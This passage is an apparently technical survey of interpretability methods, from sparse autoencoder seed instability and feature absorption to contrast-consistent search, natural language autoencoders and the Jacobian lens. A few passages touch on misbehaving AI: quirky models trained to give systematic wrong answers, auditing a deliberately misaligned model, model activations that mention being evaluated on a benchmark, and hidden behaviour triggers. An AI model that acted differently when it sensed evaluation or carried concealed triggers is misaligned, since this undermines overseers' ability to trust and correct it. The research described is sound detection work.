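### Different seeds, different atoms

Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often learn different atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if their atoms and their encoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In autoencoders with about 33,000 latents trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared. In autoencoders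 with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of each one's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents have clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10. An analyst who trains one dictionary can therefore miss interpretable concepts that another run would find.

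In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each atom in the other 95 dictionaries, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than the earlier 42%, but the network, layer and dictionary size differ, and the matching rule ignores the encoder.

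The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. The last two columns give the share of latents that reappeared in at most 5% and at least 95% of the other runs:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Almost never reappear | Almost always reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on codes | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK trained for several values of K | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
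| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Reconstruction can improve without making the latents less stable. With 93 active latents, JumpReLU explained 90.2% of the variance, and 3.8% of its latents almost never reappeared. TopK reached the same accuracy with 80 active latents, but 11.8% of its latents almost never reappeared. More training improves stability only up to a point. For the main TopK autoencoder, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

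Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the unstable latents worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for these being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while the stable ones tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings.

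One explanation for unstable atoms is that several concepts share a small subspace, and each run finds different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated this with 80 concepts in general positions in 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. Atoms for the first group reappeared in nearly every run, but atoms for the second reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also accounted well for the unstable atoms of other runs. However, the unstable atoms still had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for stable atoms. This is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, so the simulation may explain only part of the instability.

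Local optima are another possible cause of disagreement between seeds, and the one Paulo and Belrose emphasise. Even if the best dictionary is unique, training can end at different solutions that no small adjustment improves. Disagreement therefore shows that a single run hasn't identified the concepts, but it doesn't prove that they are unidentifiable.

### Splitting

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its concepts. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words beginning with capital L and lower-case L in one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. They detect such splits by training probes on the best one, two, three or more latents. If adding a latent sharply improves the probe, the concept is probably split.

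*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why larger dictionaries keep splitting concepts. The activation (2, 1) from the sparse example contains both music and France. With the true atoms scaled to length 1, its codes are 1 and 1.41, which add up to 2.41. A single atom pointing along (2, 1) needs a code of only 2.24. In general, the codes of atoms with length 1 must add up to at least the length of the activation, and an atom pointing in the same direction as the activation achieves this minimum.

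If the dictionary is large enough, the ReLU autoencoder's loss is therefore lowest with one atom for every direction in which activations lie from the offset m. The only exceptions are activations so close to the offset that representing them would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. Dorrell also proved that a sufficiently wide dictionary has no bad local optima. Such a dictionary would thus avoid one cause of seed instability, but its atoms would describe individual inputs rather than reusable concepts.

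Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily harmful, because people can still recognise the parts, and separate latents for "L" and "l" may even be convenient. But splitting means the number of latents for a concept is partly the analyst's choice, so the number is poor evidence of how finely the network divides that concept.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose c in the sparse example marks Paris instead of music, and d still marks France. Every text about Paris is also about France, so c occurs only with d. The non-zero activations are then (1, 1) for France alone and (2, 1) for Paris.

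| Text | Activation | Active latents with the true atoms, (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Active latents with the atoms (1, 1) and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About France but not Paris | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| About Paris | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second is sparser, so it gets a lower penalty even though it is the wrong one. Its first latent looks like a France latent but is inactive on texts about Paris. Its second latent has absorbed the France direction, because its atom (2, 1) is the sum of the directions for Paris and France. Unlike splitting, absorption doesn't require extra latents.

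TopK has no penalty on the codes, so with K = 2 its loss would be the same for both dictionaries. In a large dictionary, however, absorption frees one of the K places for another latent that can reduce the error, so absorption can lower the TopK loss too.

More data of this kind wouldn't help, because the activations would be exactly the same whether the concepts were "France" and "Paris", which overlap, or "France without Paris" and "Paris", which don't. The classical identifiability result avoids the problem by assuming that every combination of concepts occurs, including Paris without France.

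Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a simulation, using four concepts whose directions were at right angles and an autoencoder with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the broader concept's latent was inactive whenever the narrower concept was present, as in the example.

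They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A latent for that word was active instead. The atom of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model used the absorbed component.

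Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. None identified first letters as well as a linear probe, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. First letters are an unusually clear hierarchy, so absorption may be less common elsewhere. But a latent that seems to track deception could have similar gaps, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal them.

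Dorrell generalized the result by showing that in an optimal sparse dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is, unless their atoms are identical. Among about 14 million pairs of latents from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, none violated the pairwise form of this condition on text like the training data, but violations appeared on French, German and code. The lack of nested latents in a dictionary therefore results from the objective and provides little evidence about whether the network represents hierarchies.

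### Dense and correlated concepts

Sparse dictionaries also split concepts that are rarely absent. Formality in the original running example is almost never zero and can be positive or negative, but an ordinary autoencoder's codes can't be negative. It therefore needs two latents with opposite atoms, one for formal and one for informal sentences, so anyone counting latents would count this one variable twice. Dorrell proved that two latents are always enough for a single dimension, and that one is enough if the penalty is small and the variable is at its minimum for more than half of the inputs. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that latents active on 10% to 50% of inputs in Gemma 2 formed opposite pairs, which disappeared when they allowed negative codes.

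Under Dorrell's conditions, a dictionary can keep separate atoms for two correlated concepts as long as each concept still varies over its full range when the other is absent. It may merge them when some combinations of the concepts never occur. For example, if at least one of the two is always present and their directions are similar, merging them can reduce the dictionary's loss.

A poor choice of sparsity can also prevent recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a simulation with 128 known concepts, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. With real networks, nobody knows the correct K, and reconstruction quality is a poor guide because it normally improves as K increases.

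### Effective interference

Researchers often judge a dictionary by the cosine similarities between its atoms, on the assumption that overlapping atoms interfere with one another. But two atoms can interfere only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between atoms i and j, both of length 1, as

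Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the atoms' cosine similarity, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their codes on those inputs. A positive value means the two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction, and a negative value means they partly cancel.

In the sparse example with music and France, ρ is 0.71, π is 0.01 and M is 1.41, so the effective interference is 0.01. If the two topics never occurred together, it would be 0, although the cosine similarity would still be 0.71. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 that are active together on half of all inputs, with codes of 1, have an effective interference of 0.05, five times that of music and France.

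The two measures can move in opposite directions. As Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, the overall overlap between atoms rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training evidently separated the atoms that were often active together and let the others overlap.

Interference still remained in autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, where its positive and negative terms together amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. The encoder could still separate the concepts because its weights for a given latent were nearly perpendicular to the atoms that were often active with that latent.

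Low effective interference doesn't show that the atoms are right. In the Paris example, the wrong atoms (1, 1) and (2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, but they are never active together, so their effective interference is 0, which is lower than the true atoms' positive value. Costa and Tolooshams say that their measure can't identify splitting or absorption and doesn't measure a dictionary's quality.

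### Manifolds broken into many latents

Continuous concepts cause a related problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a concept that forms a curve or surface. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the curve or surface. In shattering, separate atoms represent separate stretches of it. In dilution, many atoms with overlapping ranges jointly represent it, and no small group of them is enough.

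Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1. Two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), can reconstruct every month if the offset is (−1, −1), which keeps the codes from being negative. But most months need both latents, and the codes add up to 2 on average. With twelve atoms, one for each month, each input needs only one latent, with a code of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours shattering, for the same reason it favours absorption.

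Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder, including the Matryoshka type, on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curved concept, they added the most useful atoms one at a time and measured how well the chosen atoms reconstructed it. Accuracy kept improving even when there were many more atoms than dimensions in the curve, which points to dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The reconstructions preserved the curve, but it could not be seen in any single latent.

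In simulations with 48 known shapes, dictionaries captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active latents. They shattered the shapes when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds are another cause of seed instability, because many different sets of local atoms can cover the same curve equally well.

To put a split concept back together, an analyst has to find out which latents belong to it. Cosine similarity failed at this in a test with the three best latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Atoms for neighbouring stretches of a curve needn't point in similar directions, and atoms that jointly span the curve may be at right angles. Statistics on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, separated the three groups much better. However, the test covered only nine latents, and Bhalla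 and colleagues themselves consider such grouping an unreliable workaround.

Splitting a curve into separate latents is not always a failure. Gupta and colleagues' evidence suggests that the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B is seven points with no meaningful values between them, in which case one latent per day is a good description. The case for treating dilution as a failure is stronger for years or temperatures, where intermediate values clearly exist.

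### Anchoring atoms to the data

Archetypal dictionaries address seed instability by restricting where atoms can lie. In the method that Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed for image networks, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are 32,000 typical activations, the k-means centres of the data. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of these centres. The small correction Λ lets atoms move slightly outside the range of such averages.

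Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from four runs. On the image network DINOv2, it was 0.54 for TopK and 0.93 for the archetypal version, and both explained about 89% of the variance. Two variants of NMF were just as stable but explained only 55% and 67%.

The archetypal atoms also recovered known concepts better. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, ran them through image networks, and checked whether each type of object had a latent that indicated its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the archetypal version and 81% for TopK. These dictionaries had as many atoms as there were types of object, a number an analyst wouldn't normally know.

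Some of the gain in stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the k-means centres, in a fixed order, so runs that use the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. Ordinary autoencoders begin with a different random dictionary in each run.

Stable atoms can also be wrong. In the Paris example, every weighted average of the activations points between (1, 1) and (2, 1), unless the analyst first subtracts the mean. Without the correction Λ, an archetypal dictionary could not contain the true Paris direction (1, 0), and every run could return the absorbed atom instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that finding a latent in repeated runs doesn't validate its meaning.

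Combining runs can also improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several autoencoders first.

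### Nested training against absorption

The Paris example shows why Matryoshka training reduced absorption in Bussmann and colleagues' tests. If the first latent has to rebuild the activation by itself as well as possible, it must be active on texts about Paris, because otherwise the whole activation (2, 1) would count as error.

However, the nested loss doesn't recover both true atoms. Suppose 9% of texts are about France alone and 1% about Paris, and the loss gives equal weight to reconstructions from one latent and from two. Without a sparsity penalty, the best first atom is about 2 degrees from (1, 1), which is nearly the France direction. The second atom only has to supply what the first leaves over. That remainder is at right angles to the first atom, so the second atom is roughly (1, −1), which is close to the filter for Paris rather than the pattern for Paris, (1, 0). Nested training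 can therefore correct when a latent is active without giving the right direction for steering.

### Whether a dictionary has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose instead take seed instability to mean that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the network uses. On this view, two runs can produce different atoms without contradicting each other, just as two maps can divide a country into different regions. Bhalla and colleagues' equally good coverings of a curve fit this view well.

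How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaks is based on interventions as well as a dictionary, so it would hold even if a dictionary trained with another seed divided the same curve differently. The choice of dictionary matters more for steering. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* points out that the same change to a concept produces different changes to the activations under two different dictionaries, so steering results from one may not carry over to the other.

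The strongest claims about a network require the most complete dictionaries. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a network to verify, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary can't support that conclusion if each training run misses some concepts, or if its latent for lying is inactive on some kinds of lie.

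## Methods that combine classes or fit none of them

Listing all of a network's features may not be feasible, but many analysts care about only one property, such as whether a statement is true. They can often supply some information about that property without labelling every input, and some methods use this information. Others combine labels with dictionaries, or take their list of concepts from language or from the network itself.

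### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction for truth without labels saying what is true. The analyst writes each statement twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false", and saves the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the answer. Exactly one version is right, but nobody records which. A linear probe σ(w·h + b) gives the outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

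L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term favors confident outputs. Without it, the probe could reach a loss of zero by outputting 0.5 every time. The second term is 0.25 for two outputs of 0.5, but only 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. Before training, the analyst subtracts the average h⁺ from every h⁺ and the average h⁻ from every h⁻, because otherwise the probe could reach a loss of zero just by detecting the word "true".

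The CCS loss is zero for a probe that outputs 1 for every right version and 0 for every wrong one, and also for a probe that does the opposite. The loss therefore can't determine which output means true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* resolves this by using a labelled validation set to reverse any probe whose AUROC is below 0.5. The paper also cites a finding by Roger that this small amount of supervision is enough to give some probes with random weights a high AUROC, so a CCS result needs a comparison with random probes.

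A more serious problem, which Farquhar and colleagues raised in 2023, is that properties other than truth also satisfy the loss. If a character called Bob believes a statement, he disbelieves its negation, so a probe that follows Bob's beliefs can also reach zero loss. Any yes-or-no property of the statement will do, such as whether it is about sport. The probe only has to output 1 for the "true" version of sports statements and for the "false" version of all others. A linear probe can only follow properties that the network represents linearly, but CCS may well find whichever of these is most prominent.

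The researchers trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's. On their scale, 0 is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 1 is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. CCS scored 0.54, compared with 0.75 for logistic regression on the same kind of pairs. When CCS was trained on all of Alice's and Bob's examples together, it scored only 0.15. A related method that uses the first principal component of the differences within pairs fell from 0.54 to 0.36. The mixed data contain two sets of answers that are both consistent under negation, so lower scores would be expected if the criticism is right,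 although these data also include harder questions.

CCS fits a probe, so it is clearly model-based, but it is hard to classify by its use of labels. It uses the knowledge that two versions of a statement contradict each other, plus enough labels to choose a sign, instead of a label for each statement.

### Autoencoders trained on shifts

A sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2025, also learns from pairs, but the members of a pair may differ in several unknown concepts. It applies sparse coding to the difference between their activations:

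h′ − h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

The analyst doesn't say which concepts changed. The extra information is that only a few did.

Taking differences between activations can make a concept sparse. In the original running example, tense and formality are almost never zero, so sparse coding of the activations fails. But suppose some pairs of sentences differ only in tense and others only in formality. Going from (3, 2) to (1, 2) changes the tense and gives the shift (−2, 0). Going from (3, 2) to (0, −1) changes the formality and gives (−3, −3). Each shift is a multiple of a single atom, so sparse coding can recover both (1, 0) and (1, 1) if it allows negative codes. Subtraction also cancels anything common to all activations, including the large average that can leave an ordinary autoencoder's latents dead.

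The method works only if each concept sometimes changes without the others. If every rewrite from present to past tense also makes the sentence more formal by 1, the shift is always (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), and nothing in training leads the autoencoder to split it into tense and formality. The method also assumes that a given change moves activations by the same vector wherever they start. If the months lie on a circle, moving from January to April gives (−1, 1), but moving from April to July gives (−1, −1), so no single atom represents "three months later".

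The atoms are patterns of shift, so they are natural candidates for steering. They are less convenient for detection because a single sentence has no shift to encode.

### Predicting activations from labels

Dictionaries don't have to be unsupervised. With labels for several concepts, an analyst can compute one atom for each value of each concept and approximate an activation by adding up the atoms for its labels:

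h ≈ average activation + u(past) + u(formal) + …

The easiest way to get an atom is to average the activations that share a label and subtract the overall average. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues computed dictionaries from labels to compare with sparse autoencoders. If a dictionary built from the right concepts can't reconstruct the activations or control the output, it would be unfair to expect an unsupervised one to do so.

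Averages double-count when the labels are correlated. Suppose formality in the running example is always 2 or −2, both tenses are equally common, and 75% of past-tense sentences are formal while 75% of present-tense sentences are informal. The atom for "past" is (2, 1) instead of (1, 0) because it includes some formality, and the atom for "formal" is (2.5, 2) instead of (2, 2) because it includes some tense. Their sum is (4.5, 3), but the activation of a formal past-tense sentence is (3, 2). Fitting all the atoms together by least squares removes the error here, because each atom is then fitted only to what the others don't explain.

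The encoding probe, which dates from May 2026, uses the same idea to measure how much of an activation a set of labels can account for. Unlike an ordinary probe, it predicts activations from concepts, by fitting

h ≈ b + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …

where each f is a labelled feature of the input and each β is a vector. This is a forward model in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, so the β vectors are patterns.

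The two kinds of probe can score very differently on the same concept, because an ordinary probe can decode a concept accurately even when the concept is a very small part of what the activation contains. In the original running example, an ordinary probe decodes tense perfectly. But tense accounts for only 1/9 of the total variance of the activations, and formality for the other 8/9, so an encoding probe given only the tense label has an R² of 0.11.

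With several features, the analyst can also drop one and see how far R² falls. In the correlated example, tense explains 45% of the variance by itself, but adding it to a probe that already has formality raises R² only from 93% to 100%. Both figures are correct, but the 45% includes variance that tense shares with formality, which the 7-point increase excludes. The analyst can exclude this shared variance only if somebody has labelled formality. Otherwise, the analyst would attribute the full 45% to tense.

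Both methods use labels and fit a model, so they belong in the same cell as trained probes. The grid omits the direction of prediction, which matters at least as much here. In that respect, a supervised dictionary is more like a sparse autoencoder's decoder than like a classifier.

### Concept cones

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a list of labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the class from those scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* treats bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders as two ways of choosing the same kind of object. Both learn a set of directions D₁, D₂, … and give each input non-negative amounts of them. The directions therefore define a cone, the set of all vectors

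α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + …, with every α at least 0

Labels select the cone in a bottleneck model, and reconstruction and sparsity select it in an autoencoder.

This comparison can be used to test whether an unsupervised dictionary contains concepts that people have labelled. For each direction in the bottleneck model, the researchers find the best sparse, non-negative combination of the autoencoder's atoms. Coverage is the total squared length of these approximations divided by that of the original directions. Their other measures include how well a linear map predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from the autoencoder's codes (R²).

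They compared trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones that still had random weights. These are the results for three image networks on ImageNet:

| Network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Coverage ranks the random dictionaries far above the trained ones. According to the paper, this is because randomly scattered directions form a very wide cone, which contains almost anything. R² correctly ranks the trained dictionaries higher, but it isn't a safe measure by itself either, because the random dictionaries still reached an R² of 0.71 to 0.85 on a smaller data set of bird photographs.

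Coverage may also be low because a bottleneck model's directions are filters, which it uses to read concepts, whereas an autoencoder's atoms are patterns. In the sparse example, the filter for music is (1, −1), and the correct atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The closest vector to the filter in the atoms' cone is (1, 0), so coverage is only 0.5 even though the dictionary is exactly right. Comparing the bottleneck's directions with the autoencoder's encoder weights would avoid this problem.

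The researchers tested six types of autoencoder, and none was best on every measure. They say the measures are for diagnosis and shouldn't be used alone, and that a bottleneck model reflects the choices and biases of whoever supplied the concepts. A dictionary that matches the bottleneck model has recovered those concepts, but the match is little evidence about the dictionary's other atoms.

Classifying methods by their use of labels is still useful when they share a geometry, because they can fail for different reasons. If two methods both return cones, one can fail because its labels are confounded and the other because its sparsity penalty favours the wrong atoms.

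### Concept Component Analysis

Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of concept directions, but they leave open what the amounts mean. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive an answer from the way language models learn. They treat concepts as hidden variables z₁, z₂, … that give rise to both a text x and its next token. Their theorem says that the activation from which the model predicts the next token is approximately

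h(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

with one entry for every possible value of every concept. On this account, an activation is a linear mixture of log-probabilities. The amount of a concept is a measure of how strongly the text implies it.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The model's output vectors for different tokens must vary in as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions.
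- The text must almost determine the concepts.
- Learning that one token rather than another comes next must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

Liu and colleagues consider these requirements mild. The one that seems most doubtful is that the text nearly determine the concepts, since a short prompt can easily leave its topic or the writer's intention unclear.

If the theorem holds, the usual sparsity penalty has the wrong effect, because it pushes log-probabilities towards zero, and a log-probability of zero means certainty. For example, if a text is about music with probability 0.99, the log-probabilities are −0.01 for "music" and −4.61 for "not music". The penalty would push both towards zero, as if both were certain. Concept Component Analysis therefore applies the penalty after a roughly exponential function, which turns the log-probabilities into something like probabilities.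 It also drops the ReLU from the encoder, because log-probabilities are negative.

This connects the method with supervised probes, because a logistic probe estimates log p − log(1 − p), the difference between two of the theorem's entries. Liu and colleagues use such probes as their standard of comparison. They train the probes on pairs of texts that differ in one of 27 concepts, then correlate the probes' outputs with the unsupervised features. The best version of the method had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 across several small language models, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders.

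The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same theorem motivates both the method and the standard used to judge it. An independent test gave weaker results. Classifiers trained on a few examples from each of 113 data sets often did better with the new features than with those of sparse autoencoders, but the differences weren't statistically significant. However, on eight data sets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, the new features did better in nearly every case.

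The method is still unsupervised and model-based, and like sparse autoencoders, it relies on sparsity to make its solution identifiable. The theorem covers only the final activation, so it gives no direct reason to expect log-probabilities in the middle layers, where most work on concepts takes place.

### Natural language autoencoders

All of these methods return numbered directions or require the analyst to list concepts in advance. A natural language autoencoder returns text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the sparse code in the middle of an autoencoder with a few paragraphs of English. They use two copies of the language model under study:

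1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation h, suitably scaled, takes the place of its embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the explanation. A learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.
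3. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The error can't pass back through the choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

Starting from plain copies of the model didn't work, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%, and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial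 style helped keep the text readable.

The method uses no labels for particular concepts, but the guesses are a form of supervision, because the verbalizer learns from them what sort of thing to mention in an explanation. The method is also hard to place on the model axis. It fits two very large models, but no equation links a given concept to the activation. An analyst who reads "the user is a native Russian speaker" can't tell which part of the vector led to those words.

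Explanations can still lead to findings that would be hard to reach with a fixed list of concepts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

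The researchers also edited explanations to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They took an explanation of an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere. They then used the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two texts as a steering vector. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time. In a second test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. This test is better evidence because the edited words were not the ones the researchers hoped to see in the output.

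Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. On 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, the method's explanations mentioned being evaluated, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The contrast between benchmark and ordinary use is more informative than these two percentages, which mean little on their own because the researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens had such an explanation.

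The main weakness is that the explanations can be fluent without being faithful. Many of their claims are false, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more often true. However, they could check only claims about the input text, because there is no way to look up whether claims about the model's reasoning are correct. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A model that read only the prompt would probably also do well on most of their tests of the explanations' content.

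*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the explanations depend on the initial guesses by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differ only in what Claude was asked to write. When the guesses included irrelevant praise of ancient Carthage, reinforcement learning removed nearly all of it, since those words didn't help the reconstructor. False guesses had a more lasting effect. After training, 99.3% of the claims from an autoencoder that started with deliberately false guesses were false or otherwise implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started with honest guesses. Training also made the honest version less accurate, reducing its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

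The result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true explanations. One reason may be that nearly all explanations, including the false ones, quote the last token of the text correctly, and this seems to carry much of the information. A version trained on only the paragraph about the last token still explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used a small model and little data. The same post reports that the explanations for Opus 4.6 are much better, with 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details plausible, although that autoencoder reconstructs activations less accurately.

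Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that the model can't describe. They add that the method takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of output. They recommend it for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then test.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also describes activations in words, but without training a second model. It takes its list of concepts from the network's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the lens, which is meant to find the words that the model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an activation in a middle layer changed slightly.

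For one prompt, the answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. It shows how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final-layer activation at position t′. The lens averages this matrix over all positions t, all later or equal positions t′, and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The network already has a matrix U that turns final activations into a score for every token. To read an activation h, the analyst therefore computes

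scores = U · norm(J h)

where norm is the network's usual rescaling step, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Each token also has its own direction in layer ℓ, the corresponding row of UJ.

The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to express a concept from whatever the model is doing with that concept in one prompt. But opposite effects can cancel in the average. If a direction raises the score of "orange" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it.

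The logit lens and the tuned lens are older methods that differ from the method using J only in their choice of matrix. The logit lens leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. It works well in late layers but badly in early ones. The tuned lens uses a separate matrix for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. According to the paper, it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

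The Jacobian lens is most interesting for what it shows about those intermediate steps. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the activation's components along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

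The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors into a part that a few lens directions could explain and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's lens part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5%. This is strong evidence that the lens part is the one that matters for naming a concept, though the result is less surprising because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on words.

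A concept can affect the network without appearing in the lens. Tense is one of the paper's examples. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage set in the past, its predictions matched the tense, but "past" never appeared among the top readings. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. A probe for tense might well succeed in both cases. A concept's absence from the readings therefore shows only that the model isn't close to putting it into words.

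In the running example, suppose later layers give the word "past" a score equal to the first coordinate minus the second. The derivative of this score is (1, −1) in every context, so (1, −1) is the lens direction for "past". This direction is also the ideal probe, so it has the same drawback as a steering vector, although finding it requires no labels.

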